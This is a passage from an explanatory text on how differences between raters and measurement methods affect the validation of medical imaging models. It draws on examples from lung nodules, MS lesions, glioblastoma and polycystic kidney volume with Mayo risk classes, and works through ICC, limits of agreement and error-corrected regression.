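Knowing the diagnosis can also affect how a rater measures, as in Castro and colleagues' example of a rater who knows a tumour's grade. This could not have happened in Zacharias and Svahn's study, because nobody yet knew which nodules were cancer. In a validation study of old cases, however, the diagnosis is often in the patient's file. In the example of six invented patients, diameters from source A gave an AUC of 0.875. If a rater who knew the diagnoses measured every cancer as 1 mm larger and every other nodule as 1 mm smaller, patients 4 and 5 would tie at 13 mm. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC would rise to 0.94 although the model had not improved. Hiding the diagnosis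 from the raters prevents this.

### Separating habit from scatter

Vincent and colleagues measure each rater's habit and scatter by comparing the rater with a consensus, which counts a voxel as lesion if at least half of the raters marked it. For each scan, they subtract the consensus value from the rater's value. The average of these differences is the rater's habit, which they call bias, and the standard deviation is the scatter. The invented example below applies the same calculation to nodule diameters in millimetres.

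| Nodule | Panel's value | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 8 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| C | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| D | 12 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| E | 14 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| Habit | | +1.0 | 0 |
| Scatter | | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Both raters are off by about 1 mm on a typical nodule. Averaging four measurements of each nodule would halve rater 2's scatter, provided the errors were independent. Repeated measurements would not remove rater 1's 1 mm overestimate, but a validator could subtract it.

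The result depends on who is on the panel. Four of the seven MS raters came from one centre, so they decided the consensus on any voxel where all four agreed. This makes their shared habit look smaller than it is and exaggerates the other raters' habits. To validate an existing model, it makes more sense to compare a new rater with the developers' own raters, because the model's coefficients depend on those raters' habits.

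Changing the reader adds to the variation in lung nodule measurements. *Measurement Variability of Persistent Pulmonary Subsolid Nodules on Same-Day Repeat CT* reports measurements by four readers of 69 subsolid nodules, which look wholly or partly hazy on CT. When the same reader measured both scans, 95% of the differences in longest diameter were within about 1.3 mm. When different readers measured them, 95% were within 2.2 mm. The variances are proportional to the squares of these limits, 1.7 and 4.8. Because variances add, the gap between the two is the part due to changing the reader, which is about two thirds of the variance between different readers' measurements. The rest comes from the repeat scan and each reader's own inconsistency.

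How a reader measures a nodule may depend on where it is. In *Intra- and Inter-Reader Variations in Lung Nodule Measurements*, reader A's longest diameters were on average 2.1% smaller than reader B's for nodules surrounded by lung, but only 0.2% smaller for nodules touching the lining of the lung. The limits of agreement, the range expected to hold 95% of the differences between two sources, were −8.3% to 4.1% for nodules surrounded by lung and −13.7% to 8.4% for nodules touching a blood vessel, where a reader has to decide where the vessel ends. An average over all nodules would hide this pattern and would change at a hospital with more nodules beside vessels.

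Small studies can give much wider ranges. *Determination of the optimum definition of growth evaluation for indeterminate pulmonary nodules* reports limits of −2.9 to 2.6 mm for the difference between two radiologists' software-assisted diameters, based on only 14 nodules.

Readers disagree far more about brain tumours after surgery, when the scan also shows the surgical cavity and displaced brain tissue. *Deep learning automates bidimensional and volumetric tumor burden measurement from MRI* (Nalepa, Kotowski and colleagues, 2022) reports seven readers' diameter products for 40 patients with glioblastoma. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between pairs of readers ranged from 0.22 to 0.96. Experience does not explain the pattern, because the two senior radiologists, with 20 and 18 years of practice, had an ICC of 0.58, while two readers with five and three years had the highest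 ICC.

Part of the disagreement arises because some readers habitually measure high and others low. Nalepa and colleagues also took the highest and lowest of the seven readings for each patient. Reader 2's values had an ICC of 0.97 with the highest readings, and reader 3's had an ICC of 0.81 with the lowest. Reader 2 was therefore usually at or near the top of the range and reader 3 near the bottom. The ICC between these two readers was 0.22.

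Nalepa and colleagues also built a program that outlines the tumour and then searches every slice for the longest diameter. Its values had an ICC of 0.87 with reader 2's and 0.30 with reader 3's. They take its closer agreement with the senior radiologists, readers 1 and 2, as a sign that it is more accurate than most human readers. However, a program that searches for the longest diameter will agree best with whoever reports the largest values. The senior radiologists had also approved the outlines for about 60% of the training scans, so the program may have learned their view of where a tumour ends.

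### How a network picks up a rater's habit

Training adjusts a segmentation network's weights to reduce the mismatch between its outlines and the rater's. Random scatter in the rater's outlines is unrelated to the image, so it largely averages out over many scans. But the network learns the rater's habits along with the anatomy, because they recur in every outline.

*The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training identical networks on different outlines of the same scans. Two raters outlined 21 MRI scans of people with MS. Rater 1 had four years of experience in outlining lesions, and rater 2 had ten. The study also used CT scans of 28 patients with a brain haemorrhage. One radiologist outlined the bleeding twice, once by hand and once by correcting an interactive program's suggestions, so the haemorrhage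 results compare two outlining methods rather than two people.

The overlap (Dice coefficient) was 0.73 between the two MS raters and 0.83 between the two sets of haemorrhage outlines. Shwartzman and colleagues trained a separate network on each source and compared each network's outlines of new scans with both sources.

| Scans | Network trained on | Overlap with rater 1, or manual outlines | Overlap with rater 2, or program-assisted outlines |
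|---|---|---|---|
| MS | Rater 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| MS | Rater 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Haemorrhage | Manual outlines | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Haemorrhage | Program-assisted outlines | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Every network scored higher against the source it was trained on, by 0.07 to 0.10. In MS, the network trained on rater 1's outlines agreed with rater 2 about as well as rater 1 did. If a hospital tested that network against rater 2's outlines, the score would fall from 0.82 to 0.74, and the hospital might blame its scanner or its patients.

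The networks also differed in the same direction more consistently than the outlines they were trained on. Doctors use the total volume of MS lesions to judge how severe the disease is. Rater 1's total was lower than rater 2's in 15 of the 21 scans, and the first network's was lower than the second's in 20. For the haemorrhages, the manual outlines gave the larger volume in 27 of 28 scans, and the network trained on them did so in all 28.

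Reducing the scatter between scans would by itself make a rater's habit more consistent. Suppose rater 1's totals are on average 1 mL lower than rater 2's, and the difference varies from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 1.8 mL. If the differences follow a normal distribution, rater 1 will be lower in 71% of scans, or about 15 of 21. If the networks keep the 1 mL average difference but reduce the standard deviation to 0.6 mL, the figure rises to 95%, or about 20 of 21. Reduced scatter cannot be the whole explanation, because Shwartzman and colleagues report that the differences between the networks' haemorrhage volumes were also larger than those between the raters'.

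They then trained a classifier network to identify the source of an outline from a block of the scan and the outline itself. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier's hit rate was 0.87 for the MS raters (a table in the paper gives 0.90) and 0.917 for the two kinds of haemorrhage outline. On outlines drawn by the networks, its hit rate rose to 0.90 for MS (0.93 in the table) and 0.95 for haemorrhage. The increases are small and there were few patients, but they fit the pattern in the volumes. The haemorrhage classifier may have recognised something with no clinical importance, such as the smoother edge that a program leaves.

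Training on both raters' outlines only partly reduced the problem. When the network was trained on all of rater 1's MS outlines and about a third of rater 2's, its overlap with rater 2 was 0.77, compared with 0.74 when it was trained on none of rater 2's outlines and 0.82 when it was trained only on rater 2's. Shwartzman and colleagues conclude that a few expert outlines can influence a network trained mostly on a less experienced rater's work. The evidence for this is thin, because the overlap with rater 1 should have risen as rater 2's share shrank, but it fell slightly from 0.80 to 0.78.

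Vincent and colleagues trained a separate network on the outlines of each of their seven MS raters and tested it on new scans outlined by the same rater. The size of a rater's habit had almost no relation to the network's overlap score (R² = 0.07). A network that has copied a strong habit can therefore do well in a same-rater test, and only testing it against another rater's outlines will reveal the problem.

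The habit did affect the networks' uncertainty, which Vincent and colleagues measured by slightly rotating, shifting and rescaling each image and seeing how much the outline changed. Networks trained on larger outlines were less certain, with an R² of 0.60 across the seven MS raters and 0.93 across four raters who outlined grey matter in the spinal cord. This may be because larger outlines include more of the mixed voxels at the edge, which are harder to classify.

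Training on the consensus of all seven raters cut the uncertainty by 30% compared with the average for single raters. A consensus within one centre gave little or no improvement, because combining raters who share a habit does not remove it. When a developer reports that several experts labelled the training data, it helps to know how many places trained them.

### When the choice of rater changes the score

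Raters can affect a model's validation results even if the model has learned nothing from them. Knupfer, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Diseases in the Female Pelvis*, trained a network only on MRI scans of healthy women. It reconstructs each new scan as if the anatomy were normal and flags where the two differ. Two radiologists and one inexperienced observer marked the disease on 33 scans. In one patient, the same model output had an AUC of 0.849 against the second radiologist, who had marked a fibroid, and 0.490 against the first, who had marked adenomyosis, a more diffuse disease of the womb. The average volume marked as endometrial cancer ranged from 67 to 298 mL across observers, partly because they disagreed about which patients had it.

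Doctors often decide whether to treat a small brain aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery, by checking whether it has grown. *Bayesian Aneurysm Growth Detection via Surface Displacement Modeling* (Roa Castro, Singh and colleagues, 2026) varied the rater in both training and testing. A general physician (the junior rater) and a neurologist (the senior rater) each measured 42 aneurysms on an earlier and a later scan. An aneurysm counted as growing if any diameter had increased by at least 1 mm. The two raters' diameters agreed fairly well, with ICCs of 0.71 to 0.94. However, the physician found 11 growing aneurysms and the neurologist found 8, and Cohen's kappa for these growth labels was only 0.53. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

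The model's only input is how far the aneurysm's surface has moved outwards compared with the healthy vessel beside it, not those diameters. It standardises this measurement within each group of patients and converts it into a probability of growth. Roa Castro and colleagues fitted one version to the junior rater's labels and another to the senior rater's. The two versions scored identically, and both did much better against the senior rater's labels than the junior rater's. The table also shows a simpler rule, which counts an aneurysm as growing if its volume has increased by at least 11% while the healthy vessel has stayed almost the same.

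| Labels used in the test | AUC, either version of the model | AUC, volume rule | Kappa, either version of the model | Kappa, volume rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior rater | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Senior rater | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

Roa Castro and colleagues take the identical scores as a sign that the model is robust to differences between raters. The identical AUCs follow from the model's design. It has one input, and its probability can only rise with that input, so it ranks the aneurysms in the same order whichever labels it was fitted to. The identical kappas are better evidence, because kappa depends on where the probability crosses 50%, and the labels could have moved that point. The estimate of that point was less certain with the junior rater's labels. The result does not carry over to segmentation networks, which are far more able to copy their rater, as the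 MS experiment showed.

Which method looks better also depends on whose labels are used for testing. The model clearly outperforms the volume rule on the senior rater's labels but does worse on the junior rater's. Seniority is a reason to trust the first comparison more, but both raters used calipers and the same 1 mm rule, and the study had no independent evidence of which aneurysms had grown.

### Recognising a different grading habit in another hospital's labels

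In these experiments, several raters worked on the same scans. A validator often has only two sets of labelled images, from different patients at different hospitals. Ianatchkova proposes three checks for this situation, and tries them on X-rays graded for hip osteoarthritis:

1. Train a classifier to tell which hospital an image came from. If it does no better than guessing, the images are probably similar.
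2. Compare how often each hospital gives a positive label.
3. Train a model at each hospital and test it at the other, counting how often its prediction is higher than the label and how often it is lower. The difference between the two shares is the net direction.

The third check is the most informative. Suppose that of 100 hips, 70 have grade 0, 20 have grade 1 and 10 have grade 2 or above. Hospital A calls a hip diseased from grade 2, and hospital B from grade 1. A model that copies A perfectly will miss the 20 grade 1 hips when tested at B, so its net direction is −0.20. A model that copies B perfectly will call those 20 hips diseased when tested at A, so its net direction is +0.20. This reversal points to a difference in grading, whereas a general loss of accuracy could have many causes.

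The pattern was weaker with real X-rays. Ianatchkova used the same images for both "hospitals" and changed only the cut-off, from grade 2 to grade 1. The classifier was right 51% of the time, as expected for identical images. The first model had a net direction of +0.12 even on its own hospital's labels, so that figure is the baseline for the other results. Its net direction fell to −0.02 at the second hospital, and the second model's was +0.18 at the first. When Ianatchkova blurred the images instead of changing the labels, the classifier was right every time, and the net direction stayed positive when each model was tested at the other hospital.

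Ianatchkova created these shifts by relabelling, without real raters. Two real hospitals may differ in grading, scanners and patients at once. In simulations, a difference in patients could hide a small difference in cut-off or look like one. The checks would also miss a rater who was only more erratic, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The checks can suggest that grading differs, and a validator can then confirm it by having raters from both hospitals grade the same images.

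### Raters who correct the same outline

In many clinics, software now draws the outline first and a rater corrects it. This usually makes raters agree more. In the study by Zacharias and Svahn, the three radiologists differed on 17 nodules without software and 9 with it. They still disagreed about when an outline was good enough. One accepted the software's outline unchanged for 2 of the 26 nodules, another for 7 and the third for 16.

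A shared starting outline can raise agreement without making the measurement more accurate. Suppose the true volume of an organ is 100 mL. Starting from a blank image, one rater would get 106 mL and the other 96. The software gives 88 mL, and each rater corrects only a fifth of the gap between the software's value and their own:

corrected value = software's value + 0.2 × (rater's own value − software's value)

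| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Difference between raters | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from a blank image | 106 mL | 96 mL | 10 mL | +1 mL |
| Correcting the software's outline | 91.6 mL | 89.6 mL | 2 mL | −9.4 mL |

The difference between the raters shrinks to a fifth of its original size, whether the software is good or bad. If neither rater changed anything, both would report 88 mL.

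In the colon study by Spicer and colleagues, two observers outlined 30 scans by hand, and their outlines overlapped by 0.88 on average. When they instead corrected a network's outlines on another 30 scans, the overlap was 0.98, and the time per scan fell from 56 minutes to 11. However, the overlap with earlier manual outlines hardly changed, from 0.89 for the network alone to 0.90 after correction. The corrected outlines overlapped with the network's original ones by 0.98, so the observers had moved the edges very little. They also used different drawing software for the corrections, which may account for some of the change.

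The manual outlines also contained errors. In one scan, the manual outline included the end of the small intestine, which the protocol excluded and the network correctly left out. Correcting the network's outlines also helped where it made larger mistakes. It often misplaced the boundaries between parts of the colon, and for the descending colon, correction raised the ICC with manual volumes from 0.80 to 0.93. For the whole colon, the ICC was 0.95 both before and after correction.

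Scholten, de Hoop and colleagues (2013), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Subsolid Pulmonary Nodules*, had two observers measure 33 hazy lung nodules with software. One observer left the software's outline unadjusted in 67% of cases and the other in 73%. Their average diameters were 11.2 and 11.1 mm, while two other observers had earlier averaged 12.2 mm by hand. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text describes the software's values as larger.) The close agreement between the two observers who used software doesn't show which method was more accurate. For a model built on manual diameters, the difference of about 1 mm between methods matters more than the 0.1 mm difference between those two observers.

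The same effect can make software look more accurate than it is in a validation. If Spicer and colleagues had tested their network only against corrected versions of its own outlines, its overlap would have been 0.98 instead of 0.89. To avoid this, a validator can ask raters to outline at least some of the test scans before they see the software's outlines.

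## Designing an agreement study and reading its results

In an agreement study, every source measures the same scans, so any difference in the numbers comes from the measurement. A validator uses the study to estimate the offset, scale and random error between the source used to build a model and the source a clinic wants to use. Polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which cysts slowly enlarge both kidneys, provides good examples. Doctors use total kidney volume to decide on treatment and can measure it in several ways.

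### Setting up the comparison

In manual outlining, a reader traces each kidney slice by slice. The ellipsoid formula is quicker and treats the kidney as a smooth oval:

volume = π/6 × length × width × depth

Maggialetti, Dipalma and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Kidney Volumes in Autosomal Dominant Polycystic Kidney Disease*, timed three radiologists, who took 15 to 30 minutes to outline each kidney and 3 to 6 minutes to use the formula.

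In *A rapid high-performance semi-automated tool to measure total kidney volume from MRI*, Simms, Doshi and colleagues (2019) tested a program on 61 patients with total kidney volumes from 258 to 3,680 mL. One analyst outlined every kidney by hand without seeing the program's results, and another ran the program. For 20 patients, both analysts used both methods, and the second analyst repeated the measurements a month later. The second analyst also applied the ellipsoid formula to the 51 patients with typical disease.

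| Comparison | Difference in total kidney volume (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|
| Same analyst, manual outlines a month apart | 0.5 ± 2.2% |
| Two analysts, both outlining by hand | −0.5 ± 3.5% |
| Program and manual outlines | −0.3 ± 3.8% |
| Ellipsoid formula and manual outlines | 3.1 ± 14.1% |

The program differed from a human analyst about as much as two human analysts differed from each other. The formula's differences varied far more. Changing the analyst explains only about 6% of their variance (3.5² ÷ 14.1²). The rest comes mostly from the formula or from where the analyst placed the calipers, and the study would have needed repeated caliper measurements to separate the two.

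Each combination of reader and method counts as a separate source. In *Calculation of Kidney Volumes with Magnetic Resonance* (Di Pietro, Torcitto and colleagues, 2023), an experienced reader and a beginner measured 78 kidneys. The experienced reader's ellipsoid volumes were on average 2.7% larger than the volumes from semi-automatic outlines, and the beginner's were 3.3% smaller. When Di Pietro and colleagues averaged the two readers' values, the error was only 0.3%, which hides both offsets.

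Readers should not see the diagnosis, the other source's values or their own earlier ones, and a gap of some weeks between readings makes it harder for them to remember a scan. Software usually gives the same number when it runs twice on the same scan and computer, as Gronenschild and colleagues found with FreeSurfer, so a validator who wants to know how much its values vary needs a second scan of the same patient taken soon after the first.

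The scans should cover the range of disease in the patients the model will be used for, including scans that the software handles badly. Koukoutegos, Oyen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease severity*, tested a network that outlines kidneys on CT. None of their 30 main test patients had the mildest form of the disease, so the results provide little evidence about near-normal kidneys. In 28 patients from another hospital, the average volume error was 8.1% with a standard deviation of 29.9%, which suggests a few very large failures.

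Simms and colleagues calculated that they needed 60 pairs of measurements, assuming an average difference of 2% with a standard deviation of 5% and accepting differences of up to 15%. This calculation works only if nearly all the expected differences are acceptable. For the ellipsoid formula, 95% of the differences would run from about −25% to 31%, and adding patients could not bring that range within 15%.

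### Intraclass correlation and limits of agreement

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* distinguishes reliability, which is how well a measurement tells patients apart, from agreement, which is how close to identical the values are. The ICC measures reliability and has two main forms:

consistency ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + error variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + source variance + error variance)

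The source variance comes from systematic differences between sources. For two sources with a constant offset d, it is d²/2.

Limits of agreement need no patient variance. A validator subtracts one source's value from the other's for each patient, then calculates:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

The illustrative example below compares two methods of measuring kidney volume, each with random error that has a standard deviation of 95 mL. Because both methods contribute error, the differences have a standard deviation of 95 × √2, or 134 mL, and the limits of agreement lie 263 mL above and below the mean difference.

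| SD of true volumes | Offset | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mL | None | 0.991 | 0.991 | −263 to 263 mL |
| 200 mL | None | 0.82 | 0.82 | −263 to 263 mL |
| 1,000 mL | 200 mL | 0.991 | 0.97 | −63 to 463 mL |
| 200 mL | 200 mL | 0.82 | 0.58 | −63 to 463 mL |

With no offset between the methods, the ICC drops from 0.991 to 0.82 when the patients are more alike, although both methods are as accurate as before. A specialist centre that sees every stage of a disease will therefore tend to report a higher ICC than a clinic whose patients have kidneys of similar size. The limits of agreement differ less between the centre and the clinic, provided the errors do not depend on kidney size.

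The 200 mL offset leaves the consistency ICC unchanged. In the earlier example of six patients with nodules, where source B's measurements were 2 mm higher for everyone, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.90. Consistency is enough for ranking patients, but a model with fixed coefficients and a fixed threshold needs absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for attractiveness ratings. Raters who agree only on the order of faces can pick out the top-rated ones but cannot apply a fixed cut-off score.

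Even the absolute-agreement ICC can stay high despite an offset if patients' volumes vary enough. In the example, it is 0.97 when every volume is 200 mL too high, and Koukoutegos and colleagues class 0.90 and above as excellent. They report consistency ICCs of 0.97 and 0.96 between automated and manual volumes, so a constant offset of any size would not have lowered them.

Papers often give an ICC without naming its form. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute agreement forms, along with an older one that assumes no systematic difference between sources. If all three values are nearly equal, there is little sign of a systematic difference. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the sources differ systematically and the older form is misleading.

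Limits of agreement can also mislead, because they assume that differences are about as large in small organs as in big ones, which is often untrue. Koukoutegos and colleagues found that the gap between automated and manual volumes widened as the kidneys got larger. In such cases, percentage differences or differences between logarithms work better because they give limits that scale with organ size. For example, limits of ±20% mean ±100 mL for a total volume of 500 mL and ±600 mL for one of 3,000 mL.

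The limits are also estimates, and with n patients, each has a margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(3/n) × the SD of the differences. For 60 patients and an SD of 5%, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. For the 14 lung nodules that gave limits of −2.9 to 2.6 mm, it is about 1.3 mm.

### Estimating offset, scale and random error

Random error in the developers' values flattens an ordinary regression line, but repeated measurements can correct this. Let T be the average that the developers' source would give if it measured a scan many times. A single reading X is then T plus random error, and the new source's reading is:

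W = offset + scale × T + random error

Suppose the developers' source measures a large set of kidneys twice and the new source measures them once. The invented results are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean of X | 1,000 mL |
| Mean of W | 1,150 mL |
| Variance of single X readings | 49,025 mL² |
| Variance of W | 57,425 mL² |
| Covariance of X and W | 44,000 mL² |
| Average squared difference between repeats of X | 18,050 mL² |

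The calculation takes five steps:

1. Halve the average squared difference between repeats to get the error variance of X: 9,025, an SD of 95 mL.
2. Subtract it from the variance of X to get the variance of T: 49,025 − 9,025 = 40,000.
3. Divide the covariance by the variance of T to get the scale: 44,000 ÷ 40,000 = 1.10.
4. Use the means to get the offset: 1,150 − 1.10 × 1,000 = 50 mL.
5. Subtract scale² × the variance of T from the variance of W to get the new source's random error: 57,425 − 48,400 = 9,025, again an SD of 95 mL.

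An ordinary regression line would have a slope of 0.90 (44,000 ÷ 49,025) and an intercept of about 253 mL. The validator would conclude that the new source shrinks the differences between patients, when it actually enlarges them by 10%. Without repeat measurements, the validator can still get the correct line from Deming regression, which allows for error in both sources, if the ratio of their error variances is known. Here that ratio is 1 and the slope is 1.10.

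Repeated readings reveal only the errors that change from one reading to the next. If a kidney has a large cyst bulging from one side, the ellipsoid formula may be off by a similar amount every time. When the formula is the developers' source, step 1 misses this error and the estimated scale may still be too low. When the formula is the new source, step 5 includes the error in the random part, which is correct for predicting what will happen to a group of patients, although averaging repeated readings for one patient would not remove it.

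### A study of 308 patients

*Imaging classification of autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease* (2015) introduced the Mayo imaging classification, a prognostic tool that sorts patients with typical disease into five classes using their age and their total kidney volume divided by height. It shares only the clinic's name with the Mayo lung nodule formula. In the Mayo patients, the frequency of kidney failure at ten years rose from 2.4% in class 1A to 66.9% in class 1E.

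The classes correspond to estimated yearly kidney growth. Mayo Clinic's *Predictive models and imaging biomarkers in autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease* gives the limits as up to 1.5% for the lowest class, then 1.5–3%, 3–4.5%, 4.5–6% and above 6%. For illustration, assume that everyone starts life with 150 mL of kidney per metre of height and that growth is steady:

yearly growth = (volume ÷ height ÷ 150)^(1 ÷ age) − 1

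A 25-year-old who is 1.75 m tall might have two kidneys that each measure 13 × 6.5 × 6 cm. The ellipsoid formula gives a total volume of 531 mL and a growth rate of 2.9%, which is class 1B. If manual outlining gives 575 mL because the kidneys bulge beyond a smooth oval, the growth rate is 3.2% and the patient is in class 1C.

Shi, Akbari and colleagues (2019), in *Prognostic Performance of Kidney Volume Measurement for Polycystic Kidney Disease*, counted how often this happens. They took 357 consecutive patients at a centre in Toronto and excluded 41 with an atypical pattern of cysts and 8 with other kidney diseases. Of the remaining 308, 303 had MRI and five had CT. One radiologist with over ten years' experience measured every patient with both methods, in separate sittings and without seeing the clinical or genetic results.

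The formula and outlining agreed very well by the usual statistics, with an ICC of 0.991 and an average difference of −0.6%. Total volumes differed by more than 20% in 17 patients (5.5%). Single-kidney volumes differed by that much about twice as often, in 11.4% of left and 10.7% of right kidneys, because errors in the two kidneys partly cancel when added. Yet 42 patients (13.6%) changed risk class when the radiologist used the formula instead of outlining. The formula put 25 of them in a higher class and 17 in a lower one, all by one class.

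These changes don't show up in the average difference because errors in opposite directions cancel. The ICC is high partly because the kidneys varied widely in size. The middle half of the patients had manual volumes from 730 to 2,122 mL.

Shi and colleagues did not repeat either measurement. Some of the 42 patients might have changed class if the radiologist had outlined the same scan again. A study that reports reclassification should also count the changes between two readings from the same source, since only the excess over that baseline is due to changing the source. Shi and colleagues also used only one reader, so they could not show how much the formula's results depend on who uses it. That dependence mattered in the study by Di Pietro and colleagues.

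### What a change of class means for treatment

Most of the 42 changes did not cross the line between classes 1B and 1C, which affects treatment. KDIGO (2025), an international organisation that writes guidelines on kidney disease, recommends offering the drug tolvaptan to adults in classes 1C to 1E whose kidneys still filter at least 25 mL of blood per minute (adjusted for body size), unless they have a reason not to take it. Shi and colleagues report that the formula placed 96.6% of patients in classes 1C to 1E, and 96.1% of those in classes 1A and 1B, on the same side of the line as manual outlining did. The formula moved 7 of 205 patients below the line and 4 of 103 above it.

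A patient whom the formula moves from 1C to 1B may miss out on tolvaptan, which slows the disease, while one moved from 1B to 1C may start this demanding treatment with less to gain from it. Tolvaptan greatly increases urine output, so patients have to drink enough to match it. Liver enzymes rise in about 5% of patients in the first 18 months, and all patients need liver tests monthly during that time and every three months afterwards.

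KDIGO also lets patients qualify on grounds other than kidney volume: an otherwise unexplained yearly fall in filtration of at least 3 mL per minute over the previous three to five years, or a high score on a tool that combines genetic and clinical information. A patient placed in 1B by mistake could still receive the drug in one of these ways, though a young patient whose kidneys still filter well may not yet show such a fall. KDOQI's US commentary on the guideline (2026) still describes the Mayo classes as an important way to find high-risk patients.

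The line between 1B and 1C is partly a convention. According to *Progression to kidney failure in ADPKD*, the Mayo team originally counted 1C as high risk but later grouped it with 1B as intermediate. A patient on one side of the line may have almost the same prognosis as a patient on the other, even though only one of them qualifies for treatment based on class.

For patients in 1B or 1C, Shi and colleagues suggest considering the type of mutation, family history and decline in kidney function, or remeasuring kidney volume after 12 months. If the formula gives the wrong volume because of the shape of a patient's kidneys, it may be wrong in the same direction a year later. Outlining the kidneys on the original scan would be a more direct check.

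### Why younger patients changed class more often

The share of patients who changed class fell with age:

| Age | Patients | Changed class |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 57 | 10 (18%) |
| 31–50 | 151 | 21 (14%) |
| 51–79 | 100 | 11 (11%) |

These counts are small, so the trend could be partly chance. The contrast is sharper at the treatment threshold. Shi and colleagues' sensitivities and specificities for each age group imply that 6 of the 57 youngest patients crossed it, compared with 5 of the other 251.

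The formula's percentage errors did not differ significantly between patients under 31 and older ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the extra changes to the narrower range of volumes that each class covers in young people. The classes are defined by growth rate, so the range widens with age. If all kidneys start at the same height-adjusted volume and grow steadily, the volume at the top of class 1C is (1.045 ÷ 1.03)^age times the volume at the bottom, or 1.44 times at age 25 and 2.38 times at age 60.

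Suppose the formula's results are 8% too high and the patients in class 1C are spread evenly across the class on a logarithmic scale. The error would then move 21% of the 25-year-olds into class 1D, but only 9% of the 60-year-olds. Limits of agreement that are acceptable for older patients may therefore be too wide for younger ones, who also have the most kidney function left to protect.

### Newer comparisons

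In a 2025 study by Maggialetti and colleagues, three radiologists measured 130 kidneys on CT, with ICCs of 0.998 for outlining and 0.977 for the formula. These figures measure agreement between readers using the same method, whereas the 0.991 from Shi and colleagues measures agreement between the two methods.

The senior radiologist's limits of agreement between methods were −421 to 552 mL, for single kidneys averaging about 730 mL. These limits and the reported spread of volumes imply an ICC of only about 0.86 between the methods. However, the figures are not fully consistent, because the plot with these limits gives an average difference of 66 mL, while the average volumes in the text differ by 8.5 mL.

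Maggialetti and colleagues also cite a p-value of 0.295 as evidence that the methods give comparable volumes. That test checks for a consistent difference in one direction, so it can miss large errors that balance out. They do not report how many patients would have changed Mayo class.

In *Comparison Between the Human-Sourced Ellipsoid Method and Kidney Volumetry Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared kidney volumes from a program's outlines with ellipsoid volumes from a nephrology professor and a trained clinician. The ICCs were 0.991 and 0.983, but the program's volumes were on average 160 mL higher than the professor's and 261 mL higher than the clinician's. The 32 patients' volumes ranged from 432 to 6,984 mL, and such a wide range raises the ICC.

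The reported interval of −12 to 331 mL for the difference between the program and the professor is a confidence interval for the average difference. With 32 patients, it corresponds to much wider limits of agreement, roughly −770 to 1,090 mL.

Yang and colleagues describe the Mayo classes from the program and the professor as similar:

| Class | Professor, ellipsoid formula | Program |
|---|---|---|
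| 1A | 4 | 3 |
| 1B | 10 | 10 |
| 1C | 12 | 16 |
| 1D | 5 | 1 |
| 1E | 1 | 2 |

These totals mean that at least 5 of the 32 patients changed class. The true number could be higher, because patients who swap classes with each other leave the totals unchanged. Counting every reclassified patient requires a table that pairs each patient's class from one source with their class from the other, such as the one Shi and colleagues provide.

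Koukoutegos and colleagues compared each patient's class based on their network's volumes with the class based on manual outlines. The two agreed in 27 of 30 patients on a first scan and 28 of 30 on a second, taken a median of 3.6 years later. The network's class was higher in four of the five disagreements. In the fifth it was lower, and the network had missed part of a kidney near the liver. Between the scans, the average increase in volume was 609 mL when measured by hand and 534 mL when measured by the network, so a difference between sources can also distort a patient's apparent rate of growth.

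### The volumes behind the Mayo classes

Shi and colleagues treat manual outlining as the gold standard and describe the 42 patients as misclassified by the ellipsoid formula. Outlining measures volume more accurately because it follows the edge of the kidney. But the Mayo classification, as they point out, uses ellipsoid volumes. Its developers measured volume with that formula, so switching to manual outlining could make the predictions less accurate.

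The mismatch is probably small on average. The Mayo team measured their patients with both the formula and stereology, which estimates volume by laying a grid over each slice. *Imaging classification of autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease* reports a strong correlation and no systematic difference between the two. The −0.6% in Toronto also supports a small average mismatch, but neither result shows which class is right for a patient whose kidneys are far from oval.

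Only follow-up could show whether kidney function in the 42 patients later declined at the rate expected for the ellipsoid class or the manual one, and the Toronto study measured each patient at a single point in time. KDIGO describes automated and semi-automated outlining as the most accurate way to measure kidney volume but keeps the ellipsoid formula as an option. A hospital that switches to outlining therefore follows the guideline but also changes the measurement source for the Mayo classes.

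## Predicting the effect of a measurement difference on a model

An agreement study needs no diagnoses. Once it has given the offset, scale and random error between two sources, a validator can estimate what a change of source will do to a model before collecting any outcomes. This is simplest for a logistic model such as the Mayo formula, which adds its inputs together as log-odds. (The odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25.)

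### Offset and scale

The 2019 simulations by Luijken and colleagues start from a model with one input:

log-odds = ln(4) × X

X is the number of standard deviations (SDs) by which the patient's measurement exceeds the average, and each extra SD multiplies the predicted odds of disease by 4. A source that reads half an SD too high therefore multiplies every patient's predicted odds by √4, or 2.

| Risk, developers' source | Risk, source reading half an SD higher |
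|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |

As with the six nodule patients, the offset does not change the patients' order, the AUC or the calibration slope. It only makes the average predicted risk too high, raising it from 50% to 62% when half of these patients have the disease.

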